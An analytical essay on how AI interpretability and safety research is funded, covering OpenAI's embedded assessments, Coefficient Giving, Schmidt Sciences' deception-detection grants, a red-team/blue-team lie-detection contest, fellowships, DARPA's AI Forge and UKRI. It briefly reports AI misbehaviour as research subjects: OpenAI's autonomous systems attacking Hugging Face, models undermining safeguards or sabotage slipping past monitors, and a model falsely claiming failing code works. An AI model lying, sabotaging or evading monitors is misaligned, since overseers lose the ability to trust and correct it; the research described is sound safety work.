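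OpenAI's embedded assessments give independent evaluators a little access to the company's systems. Altman had promised them "employee-like access" in September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The four agreements announced in November give them much less. Three of the agreements differ in how the results can reach the public.

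| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own safeguards | Two reports, including an account of the limits on its work | OpenAI can request removal of confidential evidence; information from employees needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report over which it has editorial control | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
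| Goodfire | Model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training | Some lessons and findings as the work continues | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR, the fourth organisation, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access.

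Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's premises, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. They can ask for more access during the work. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce will say so publicly and explain how the refusal affected its conclusions. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will get the complete, unredacted report.

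Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the deal. If OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined.

Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Von Arx argues that employees tell evaluators about problems the evaluators wouldn't have thought to look for. OpenAI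 replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

These limits determine how much of the resulting knowledge becomes a public good. Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's monitors would miss a certain kind of sabotage, and OpenAI asks it to remove the transcripts that show this. The public would still learn about the weakness, but nobody else could repeat the analysis. OpenAI could have a good reason to ask, since the transcripts might teach someone how to evade the monitors. The ban on publishing results about internal models hurts outside science more, because those models may include the company's most capable ones.

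Goodfire's agreement is the most directly concerned with interpretability and has the least public purpose. Its researchers could discover something important about how training produces misbehaviour, but other developers would learn of it only if Goodfire and OpenAI included it in the findings they release. Mowshowitz is still happy that OpenAI is getting the help, which may well be the right attitude for safety at OpenAI, even if the public learns little.

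### Whether usefulness brings in too much money

Some people on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, suspect that interpretability gets too much attention. If they are right, commercial demand is a possible reason. Companies hire interpretability researchers to debug products, investors fund start-ups to sell the same service, and donors add grants because the field looks successful. Besides crowding out and higher salaries, this could make it harder to hire people for other kinds of safety research.

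People who agree that research effort is misallocated can disagree about the cause. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks, the critic of mechanistic interpretability, wrote that one approach had been too dominant for years and blamed a culture of "genius worship". Nanda's team thinks researchers do too much basic science because they find it appealing. Neither explanation depends on commercial incentives. The team's verdict on sparse autoencoders shows that overinvestment in one method is possible, but that method was largely a bet on general understanding, so the episode is weak evidence that customers' demands cause the excess.

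Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that anyone can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. This resembles Nelson's old argument about basic research.

Another commenter replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest, incremental work, which can substantially reduce the risks from AI without a deep theory of intelligence. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, but the field put this aside when it began to optimise results that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to make history fit a theory like this afterwards.

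Commercial demand can produce too much of one kind of interpretability and too little of another. If a diagnosis costs $2 million and is worth $5 million to the developer that orders it, the developer will buy it without any help. But if a better way of checking whether diagnoses are right costs $10 million to develop and is worth $3 million to each of ten organisations, none of them will pay for it alone, even though it is worth $30 million to them together. A hundred more orders for diagnoses might make matters worse, if they bid up researchers' pay until the checking method costs $15 million.

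If one developer comes to depend on diagnoses so heavily that the method for checking them is worth more to it than the method's full cost, it will fund the method on its own, though it may not share it.

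## Philanthropic grants and fellowships

A foundation can pay for research that no single company would fund, such as a better way of checking diagnoses, because it doesn't need to capture any of the benefit. But it usually has to pay before it knows whether the work will succeed, and it doesn't get the feedback a company gets when its own model goes wrong.

A lot therefore depends on the terms of the grant, including the question, the recipients, the amount, the reporting requirements and what happens if the project fails. With an ordinary grant, researchers keep the money if the project fails, but they may find the next grant harder to get. This gives them some reason to present weak results as promising. A funder can reduce that temptation by asking in advance for negative results to be reported, or by testing the results itself.

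### How Coefficient Giving chooses

Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gives more to AI safety than any other donor. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's staff usually find grants through their own research rather than applications. They therefore often choose both the question and the recipient, and a good researcher they haven't heard of may have to wait for an open call.

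Two of Open Philanthropy's open calls for technical safety research included interpretability. Chris Olah wrote the interpretability section of the 2021 call, which let applicants ask for up to $1 million over two years. Asking Olah was a sensible way to get expert advice, but it meant that a founder of the circuits approach described what good work would look like. Open Philanthropy later supported David Bau's group at Northeastern University, which studies the internals of language models. The 2025 call was much broader, and Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months across 21 areas of technical safety, several of them in interpretability.

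Between the two calls, a LessWrong post in October 2024 criticised the balance of the grants. Its author calculated from the public database that about two-thirds of the roughly $28 million given for technical safety that year had gone to evaluations and benchmarks, which mostly measure what a model does rather than explain why. Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents in late 2023, which probably explains much of the imbalance. Because a single call can greatly influence where the money goes, one year's grants are weak evidence that a funder neglects a subject.

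The database is also incomplete. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025, but the database shows $324.3 million for its whole main AI fund. It is missing three large grants: $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for the safety group Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

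Even without those three, the average grant from the main AI fund rose from about $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in the part of 2026 that the database covers. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI grant teams. If they handled the $409 million listed for its two relevant funds in 2025, that was about $9.5 million each. Large grants save these people's time, but they suit established organisations better than a professor with two students. Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September 2026, goes further towards large grants, offering founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

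Coefficient also invests in some for-profit AI companies. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies affected by the AI policy work it funds. In the earlier model, this sets its captured share to zero.

### Schmidt Sciences and the bet on deception

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, specifies the question much more precisely. In March 2026 it opened a pilot programme for interpretability methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer them away from it. It defines deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. This includes plain lies, flattery at the expense of truth, selective omission and misleading confidence.

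Applicants could request $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years, including the full amount for a one-year project. They could receive computing time instead of money to buy it. Schmidt caps overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, at 10%, so at least $900,000 of a $1 million grant pays for research. Staff and outside reviewers judge proposals on rigour, likely impact, feasibility, team, value for money and fit with the research agenda.

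The most useful condition is that the tools should outperform methods that have no access to the model's weights, so a grantee can't succeed merely by producing a plausible account of the model's internals. Schmidt also rules out work on sparse autoencoders that doesn't measure whether they improve monitoring or steering. This should keep it from funding better reconstruction scores that have little practical value, the problem Karvonen and colleagues identified.

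The same condition excludes a lot of basic research. Work on predicting how a model will generalise, general-purpose auditing and scientific discovery is out of scope unless the project also tests its effect on deception. In theory, though, the shortage should be largest in general methods. Anthropic's interpretability team already wants to catch harmful intentions that its models don't state, so Schmidt may be funding a question that companies would have studied anyway. Its grants could still be useful, because a university can publish results that a company might keep private and test methods on models that anyone can examine.

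Grantees write interim and final reports and meet programme officers, but Schmidt says the meetings are not evaluative. Its reporting terms do not penalise a project for failing. Schmidt also invites evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods inspired by interpretability. Such a negative result is valuable because researchers in this field have seldom published failures. But Schmidt says that signs of meaningful progress could lead to a much larger investment, which gives every grantee some reason to sound optimistic.

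An open call reaches people outside a funder's network. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), for example, sent the terms to the university's science faculty two months before the deadline. But Schmidt offers larger sums for broader safety research through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, which has one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* reports that Schmidt is most interested in ambitious proposals in the higher tier and prefers collaborations among several laboratories.

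Schmidt planned to announce decisions on both calls in the summer, but by 1 November it had named no recipients. The person who led its AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and its website listed no successor. With no awards or papers to examine, anyone assessing the interpretability call can judge only its design.

### A contest with hidden lies

Schmidt also funded a contest, Aletheia's Quest, which took place in July 2026 and has produced results. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a match in which "red teams" create examples of deception and "blue teams" have to find the deception without knowing its form in advance. Cadenza Labs, a research group that works on lie detection, ran the contest with the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which lets researchers examine large open-weight models remotely.

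The organisers wanted to know which methods best detect lies, and how much white-box access helps. They counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it to be false, and defined a model's belief as what it consistently states when nothing pushes it to lie. In an example from Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, a model sees its code fail a test and then reports that the code works.

| | Schmidt's interpretability grant | Team that creates the lies | Team that detects them |
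|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Schmidt sets the topic, applicants the project | Organisers define a lie, the team chooses the setting | Organisers |
| Payment | $300,000 to $1 million | $10,000, up to $2,000 of computing, and $15,000 on delivery | A share of $50,000 in prizes |
| What it hands over | Interim and final reports | Data, any altered models and a short report | Code and an explanation of the method |
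| If it fails | No penalty in the reporting terms | It loses the $15,000 | It earns nothing |

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* says that nine teams made the datasets. At up to $27,000 per team, the datasets cost at most $243,000, and the prizes bring the maximum total to $293,000. That total is slightly less than the smallest grant in Schmidt's interpretability call, although it excludes the organisers' time and the contest's computing. Contestants had to release their code under an open-source licence, so even the losing methods are available to everyone.

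Part of the saving comes from the contestants' unpaid work. EleutherAI, a research group that led the practice rankings for most of the month, used two researchers and many coding agents to try about 290 versions of its detector. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, the guess used earlier for the whole field, a month of both researchers' time costs about $83,000, more than the prize fund. Of the 30 teams that signed up, 19 submitted to the practice rankings, only three of them in the first week.

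The contest scored each detector by how often it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On the practice data, EleutherAI scored 0.926 without access to the models' internals and 0.945 with it. That access cut its ranking errors by about a quarter, which is helpful but less than one might hope.

EleutherAI's method also relied heavily on a smaller model's analysis of the conversation, not just on the suspect model's internals. The smaller model first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then broke the reply into factual claims and judged whether they were deceptive. The method presented the two possible verdicts in both orders to cancel any preference for the one listed first. The white-box version added the suspect model's own judgement of the conversation. It used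 a probe only when the conversation included tool use and the reply contained no claims that the smaller model could check.

Such a method can score well because the two models know similar things. To test this, EleutherAI gathered 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, a claim not to know the answer. The wording was therefore no help in telling a lie from an honest admission, but three judge models still scored between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking only whether one judge could answer the question gave about 0.82. This shortcut would probably work less well on a model that knows much more than its judge, which is when a safety team would most want help.

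The hidden test sets were harder than the practice data. The best practice score was about 0.97, but the top white-box entry averaged 0.868 on the eight hidden sets that *The Geometry of Lies* examined. That entry had the suspect model judge its own transcript. On lies from Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which players hide their roles, the best white-box entry scored only 0.610, which random directions in a model's activity could also reach.

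*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) also used the hidden sets to test a new detector. The detector combined two differences in a model's activity, one between playing liars and playing honest characters, and the other between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. On the public benchmark that had influenced its design, it scored 0.906 on the model Llama, compared with 0.778 for a standard probe. On the contest's hidden lies, the standard probe scored 0.784, good enough for fifth place among the 30 entries, while the new detector scored 0.657 and would have come 16th.

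That reversal is a good reason to pay for hidden tests. The comparison is imperfect because some of the contest's models weren't in the public benchmark, but a funder who had seen only the benchmark would have backed the wrong detector. Al Zami and colleagues fixed their protocol before reading the test data, and they reported the poor result. They also noticed a possible fault in the contest. After its software changed on 22 July, it is unclear whether the official white-box runs on one family of models examined the altered models or the originals.

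Probes might also do better with more training data. EleutherAI found that each of the five probes it tested ranked honest answers above lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. *Did You Lie* (2026) built harder cases, including a model that uses its knowledge of the user's gender but denies having it when asked. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained a probe on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families. Its median score on such models was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the probe from *Did You Lie*. The scores come from somewhat different sets of models and lies, so the gap may overstate the improvement.

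A lie detector can win this contest without explaining anything, and asking a model to judge its own transcript barely counts as interpretability. The contest tests whether a method beats simple alternatives on unfamiliar cases, which is one part of rigorous understanding. A funder who also wants explanations could require entrants to predict how an edit to the model's internals would change its answers. EleutherAI suggests shorter rounds, with the winning methods published after each, because it learned more from one conversation with a rival after the contest than from the previous two weeks of working alone.

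### Buying researchers instead of projects

A fellowship pays for a person's time and training, and often leaves the exact research question to the fellow and a supervisor. Anthropic, for example, offered its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. The total is roughly $125,000 per person, before the cost of supervisors and staff.

Anthropic says more than 80% of its first group of fellows produced papers and over 40% later joined the company full time. If 80% of fellows produce a paper, the direct cost is about $156,000 for each one who does. A paper by two fellows would cost about twice that. One project from the programme, Shone and Dunlap's study of single neurons, tested a popular assumption about how models work instead of just adding another set of features. But we can't tell from the number of papers how many were this useful.

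MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for about three months, says that about 80% of the people who finished before 2025 now work in AI safety. Like Anthropic's figures, this doesn't show the programme's effect, because both programmes choose talented people who already want to work in the field, and some of them would have found jobs there anyway.

The cost of adding one researcher is c/(p − q), where c is the cost per fellow, p is the share of fellows who end up in the field and q is the share who would have done so without the fellowship. If c is $125,000 and p is 80%, each additional researcher costs about $156,000 when q is zero, about $417,000 when q is 50% and $1.25 million when q is 70%. An 80% figure for p is consistent with all three values of q, so a funder needs to estimate q before it can judge whether the programme is good value.

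A programme could estimate q by following up applicants it narrowly rejected. Admitting applicants near the cut-off at random would give a better estimate, since reviewers presumably can't tell them apart very well. Even then, some rejected applicants might get into another fellowship, so the comparison would understate the programme's effect relative to having no fellowship. The survey would also have to record what kind of work people do, because an alumnus who works in AI safety may have left interpretability for policy or evaluations.

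When a company runs a fellowship, part of the benefit is the chance to assess potential hires. Anthropic can watch fellows work for four months before deciding whether to hire them, so it captures much of the value and has reason to fund the programme without donors. An independent programme has a stronger case for charitable funding if its fellows spread across universities, nonprofits and several companies. Donors can also fund people at a later stage. Schmidt is recruiting up to three fellows in residence for 2027 at $160,000 each, with interpretability among its priority subjects.

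### Small grants and borrowed judgement

Someone who needs a few thousand dollars to test an idea can't wait months for a decision. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, gives grants of up to $20,000 for AI safety or biosecurity. The application takes 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. By November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200, not counting a newer programme of larger seed grants. Spending many hours checking each grant of that size would be wasteful.

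Regranting is another way to move quickly. A donor gives a budget to people who know the field, and each of them can approve grants alone. Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both use this system. About 40 people can each approve $400,000 to $500,000 of fast grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One enthusiastic regrantor can fund an idea that a committee would reject, but may also favour friends. Manifund partly guards against this by publishing proposals and grants, so outsiders can see who is funding whom.

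Small grants can be highly competitive. Grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in 2026. If each applicant spent ten hours on a proposal, together they spent 5,810 hours, about three years of one person's working time, competing for a sum that might employ two of the field's researchers for a year. BlueDot's short application form avoids most of this waste but gives reviewers less information.

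### A few donors behind many funds

A researcher with money from three funds may depend on only one or two donors. Coefficient accounted for 72% of the safety giving in Manifund's 2025 figures and 54% of the amount expected in 2026. Moskovitz, its main backer, also provided $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest. Both men also give through Lightcone Commons.

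The pattern continues in the pooled funds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences among the backers of a fund set up with four AI companies. UK AISI names Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as partners in its Alignment Project, and the person who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Few people have both the money and the interest, so the overlap isn't sinister, but a researcher whom one funder rejects may find that the next relies on similar advice.

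A dominant donor can fund a large, risky project without persuading anyone else, and it has a broad view of who is working on what, but its mistakes are also large. If Coefficient decided that circuits were a dead end, researchers who still believed in them might struggle to find funding, even if they were right. Regranting reduces this danger somewhat because it gives more people a say in how the donor's money is spent, although the donor can still end the regranting program.

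Smaller funds can be fragile too. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, but its public database shows only $1.2 million for 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant it had recommended because it objected to the recipient's public statements. A PhD student or a small laboratory can't easily plan several years of work when funding is this uncertain.

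### Too few people to supervise the newcomers

More money won't quickly produce more experienced researchers. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that safety organisations were short of senior people who could supervise juniors. Many therefore hired only people who needed little supervision. They relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, which makes it hard for capable outsiders to get started.

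These findings are impressions from interviews, mostly about technical safety in general, and MATS has an interest in the problem because its own programme addresses it. Some interviewees also said that their large organisations had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. A donor can't do much about that. Still, the shortage of supervisors fits the growth figures, because a field that expands by a fifth each year has many newcomers for each experienced person.

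The usual way of costing a fellowship hides this shortage. Suppose a senior researcher who costs $500,000 a year spends one day a week for three months supervising five fellows. The time costs $25,000, or $5,000 per fellow, which looks small compared with stipends and computing. But if no other supervisor is available, doubling the stipend budget means either that ten fellows share the same day each week or that the supervisor gives up a second day of their own research, perhaps on a question nobody else would have thought of.

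MATS's interviewees wanted more time to judge candidates because three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work well independently or only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week trials instead, which could screen four or five times as many people, though the research would suffer. Short trials suit an employer with vacancies to fill now, but a funder who wants future supervisors has more reason to offer longer fellowships.

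AI tools could make the shortage worse. Interviewees said that experienced engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors do, because they notice badly designed code. Organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. If they stop hiring juniors, they will eventually run out of people with enough experience to supervise others, and donors may have to pay for years of apprenticeship rather than a few months.

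## Government research programmes

Governments can wait longer than companies for research to pay off and have more money than any foundation, so they ought to be natural funders of the basic interpretability research that companies leave undone. But the programmes that the American and British governments opened in 2026 fund projects for only one or two years, about as far ahead as Anthropic's interpretability team plans much of its own work.

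### Explaining decisions to the user, 2017 to 2021

DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, drew up its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it for four years from 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The programme aimed to help the people who use AI systems understand them, trust them to the right degree and manage them.

Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe teams of developers working on models that are easier to explain and on interfaces to present the explanations. The programme also had to find out what makes an explanation effective, which is a question for psychologists. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists questions a user might ask, including why the system did one thing and not another, when it fails and how to correct an error.

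It is hard to trust a system to the right degree. Suppose a system that identifies vehicles in photographs is right 80 times out of 100. An analyst who accepts every answer will also be right 80 times. If explanations help the analyst correct half of the system's mistakes without rejecting any correct answers, the analyst will be right 90 times. But suppose the analyst was already correcting five mistakes without help. Persuasive but false explanations could stop the analyst from correcting them, which would lower the score from 85 to 80 while raising the analyst's trust. Researchers who asked analysts only whether they liked the explanations would record this as a success.

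XAI ended the year before ChatGPT appeared, and its focus on the user is probably the part of the programme that applies best to language models. A bank or an army still has to ask whether an explanation helps its staff make better decisions. Interpretability researchers also have to ask whether the explanation matches what happened inside the model, which a user's performance can't fully settle. An analyst may do better, for example, because an explanation happened to draw attention to the right part of a photograph.

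In 2026, DARPA wrote that many interpretability methods showed only correlations and did not scale to larger models and more varied uses. It credited academic researchers with a promising start on finding causes.

### How AI Forge chooses and pays for projects

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new programme on interpretability, AI control (keeping systems within the limits people set) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). The plan called for DARPA to lead it, together with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). DARPA announced the programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026 (*AI Forge*, 2026).

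In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The research agenda that followed, *AI Forge*, lists 15 challenges, five of them under interpretability. DARPA plans to revise it every six months.

Next, DARPA asked American universities what they could contribute. Its request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), described projects lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards each year. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

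Riverside Research administers the competition, and a company called GovSignals runs its website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the steps. A university submits a five-page abstract on one challenge, and a governing council decides which teams to invite to a "Pitch Day". After the presentations, the council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each. The winning teams have 12 months to do the research and must demonstrate their results to the council.

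Each university can submit only one abstract per round across all three subjects. At a university as large as MIT, an interpretability group may have to compete with colleagues who study attacks on AI systems before anyone at DARPA sees its idea. If the groups don't coordinate and several submit, the reviewers evaluate only the first valid abstract to arrive. The rule does reduce wasted effort. If all 129 participating institutions applied for perhaps ten awards, at least nine in ten would fail, which is over a hundred abstracts, but without the limit that number could reach a thousand.

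The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. At the earlier guess of $500,000 per researcher, that pays for three people for a year, or more if the team is mostly students. If a third of ten such awards went to interpretability, the field would get about $5 million a year, compared with a rough estimate of $61 million for all its staff.

Computing is provided separately, through the cloud. Teams estimate how much they need, and there is no fixed limit per project. University groups have rarely had access to computing on this scale, so it could be worth more than the salaries.

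However, computing is easier to provide than white-box access. DARPA promises university researchers access to frontier-scale models, and GovSignals tells applicants to estimate the "compute or model credits" they will need. Credits normally cover use of a model through its owner's interface, which returns only outputs. Unless the companies agree to provide more, a team studying a model's internal activity will have to use its computing allowance on an open-weight model.

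The companies have their own reasons to take part. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a talk by the DARPA manager in charge of AI Forge, includes a diagram of what passes through the programme, such as early software releases, intellectual property and a pool of talent. DARPA also tells companies that they can use the "brainpower" of top university researchers on problems where the companies don't yet compete with each other.

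Companies that help choose the questions could point out problems they all share but none of them will pay to solve, such as how to check whether a diagnosis is correct. They could also steer the programme towards work they were about to pay for themselves, in which case public money would simply replace theirs. DARPA says it wants to complement commercial work rather than duplicate it, but an outsider can't easily tell what a company would have done without the programme.

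The publication terms are better than in most company contracts. Teams are expected to release what they produce under permissive open-source licences, so that anyone, including a rival company, can use it. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI carries no such expectation. However, only American citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other researchers can join with approval, but the rule will keep some capable people at American universities from proposing their own projects.

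DARPA has not announced any awards. In August the programme's website showed zero active projects and zero published results. The first round has since closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. By November the site had posted the questions for a second round but had not named any winners from the first.

### The interpretability questions

The first of the five interpretability challenges comes closest to what this field usually means by understanding. Its goal is to develop methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. DARPA wants testable claims, so that an operator can audit a system when it behaves unexpectedly. A team could meet this standard with the kind of intervention that Mueller and colleagues use in their benchmark, if the method also worked on much larger models and messier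 tasks.

The second challenge concerns failures that emerge only after a long series of steps. For example, an AI agent might delete an important file at step 200 because it misread an instruction at step 12. DARPA wants methods that trace such failures without access to the model's internals. This research is useful, but most of the field would not call it interpretability because it does not examine those internals.

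Another challenge is to automate explanations, since experts can't analyse every model by hand. DARPA warns that an automated system could produce fluent accounts that are false, and asks for continuous checks on them. Natural language autoencoders have this weakness. The challenge on agents is to explain why a system chose a whole sequence of actions, and DARPA suggests tracing odd behaviour back to a particular part of training, much as Goodfire did with Olmo 3.

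The last of the five challenges is how to judge scientific work done by AI systems that know more than human experts. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, so this challenge too is mostly separate from interpretability. Counted strictly, about three of the five are about interpretability.

DARPA seems to have noticed the problem. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that the second round has only two interpretability challenges: predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. The question about scientific results has moved to a new subject, AI assurance.

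The descriptions of the original five challenges include requests for testable claims and realistic benchmarks, but no requirement that a method beat a simpler one. Schmidt Sciences does set that requirement in its call on deception. Without it, a team could end its 12 months with an impressive demonstration of a new tool even if an ordinary probe would have done the job better. The governing council could fix this by asking every team to run the obvious alternative on the same examples.

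### What DARPA means by "underfunded"

DARPA's research agenda says that certain challenges in this research lack an immediate commercial payoff, so private industry doesn't focus on them, "leaving them underfunded and under-explored". The statement covers only those challenges and is not the American government's view of interpretability as a whole.

DARPA's agenda attributes all 15 of its challenges to a gap between commercial AI and what national security agencies need. These agencies want systems that can work where lives are at stake, act faster than people can supervise, protect private information, connect securely to old equipment and pass strict certification. This explanation applies as much to defending a group of AI agents against sabotage as to explaining a model's internals. DARPA gives no spending figures for any of the challenges.

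Marge says more bluntly in the talk that "the market will not solve this organically". Anyone who runs a programme has some reason to call its subject neglected, though this doesn't make the claim false.

The claim is more convincing for some of the interpretability challenges than for others. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already pay to find the causes of bad behaviour in their models. A company has much less reason to find out whether a diagnosis still holds when the model runs on a military network, receives incomplete information and faces an enemy trying to confuse it.

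Even there, the usual public-good argument doesn't fit very well, because the main beneficiary of a model that soldiers can audit is the Department of War, a single customer with an enormous budget. If it offered to pay more for such a model, developers would have a commercial reason to do the research. The shortage DARPA describes may therefore partly result from what the government has been willing to buy. Research funding still has a role, because the department can't write a sensible requirement until somebody knows what an adequate explanation looks like.

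### Small, risky grants in Britain

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, designed a very different programme, *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*. It invites speculative research that could greatly improve people's ability to explain future AI systems. Mechanistic interpretability is one of five examples of suitable subjects. The others include plain-text explanations for different kinds of user and ways of stating how uncertain an answer is, so interpretability will get only part of the money.

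UKRI plans to spend up to £10 million. A project can cost up to £602,500, of which UKRI pays 80% (up to £482,000) and the university pays the rest. Twenty projects of the maximum size would cost £12.05 million, of which UKRI would pay £9.64 million.

| | AI Forge, first round | UKRI |
|---|---|---|
| Most the funder pays per project | $1.5 million, plus computing | £482,000, including computing |
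| Length | 12 months | Up to 24 months |
| Who sets the question | DARPA, with companies and agencies | The applicant |
| Who judges the proposals | A governing council, after a live pitch | Other applicants |
| What the team owes at the end | A demonstration of results | A report |

UKRI says it doesn't expect projects to achieve all their goals or avoid failure, and that approaches that don't work can still teach other researchers something. This should make negative results easier to report. UKRI also asks applicants to explain why they couldn't get funding through its other schemes, which gives some protection against crowding out other public funding, but not private funding.

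UKRI uses an unusual selection process in which applicants review each other's proposals. Each team must review about eight others, and teams that miss the review deadline become ineligible for a grant. UKRI ranks the proposals by these reviews, with no expert panel and no reply from the applicants. An algorithm assigns the reviews so that no team can improve its own position by marking down a competitor.

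This process spreads the judgement across many more people than a typical foundation does, so no individual will have the influence that Chris Olah had on Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. However, a large group of reviewers may prefer safe proposals, since an unconventional idea often appeals strongly to two reviewers and not at all to the other six. Because the call is so broad, a specialist in text explanations may also have to judge a proposal about circuits. UKRI will evaluate the process afterwards, so other funders may learn something from it even if the research disappoints.

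Researchers had until 20 October 2026 to apply, and projects start on 1 February 2027. The first evidence about results will probably come from the reports at the end of the first year.

Britain's AI Security Institute takes a third approach with its Alignment Project, the pooled fund for alignment research in general to which companies and foundations also contribute. The fund is a weak version of the cost-sharing agreement in the earlier worked example. It lets companies jointly fund research they all want, but none has to contribute, and those that don't can still read the results.

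Governments face the same temptation. Once a British team publishes a better method, an American company can use it for free, and British companies can do the same with anything that AI Forge releases under an open licence. If a country counts only its own benefit from its research, and that is 20% of the worldwide benefit, then by the same formula it stops spending at $19 million, as a company would. This may be why both programmes appeal so heavily to national advantage. UKRI wants Britain to be an "AI maker rather than AI taker", and DARPA writes of American dominance. Such language presumably helps to get a budget approved, but it also pulls funders towards research whose benefits stay at home, and the benefits of basic interpretability research spread easily to other countries.

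### What experts asked Washington for

Two sets of proposals from 2025 show what interpretability's supporters wanted from the American government. In March, while officials were preparing the AI Action Plan, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) called for sustained research funding, a working group on technical standards and dedicated computing for interpretability. Its four authors came from Northeastern University, Goodfire, the nonprofit Transluce and MIT.

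Bau and colleagues' main complaint was about access to models. Researchers who wanted to know how "reasoning" models work were mostly studying DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, because DeepSeek had published its weights. OpenAI had built such models first but let nobody outside the company examine their internals. Bau and colleagues feared that the best interpretability research would therefore develop around Chinese models.

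They had a point, since Goodfire used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family for its study of single neurons in November 2026, even though American open-weight models such as Google's Gemma and Ai2's Olmo 3 exist. It is less clear that this harms the United States, since an American company did the research and published it. The paper also compares today's AI companies with AOL, which lost its lead after trying to control access to the internet. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't show that closed models will lose customers, and so far many customers seem happy to pay for them.

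As a remedy, Bau and colleagues proposed a standard that would let outsiders run experiments on a model's internal activity while its weights stayed with the owner. Their example was the NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau directs. They had a stake in the proposal, since the paper asks for money for that project and McGrath's company sells interpretability research. However, they work on the problem every day, so they probably do know what they lack.

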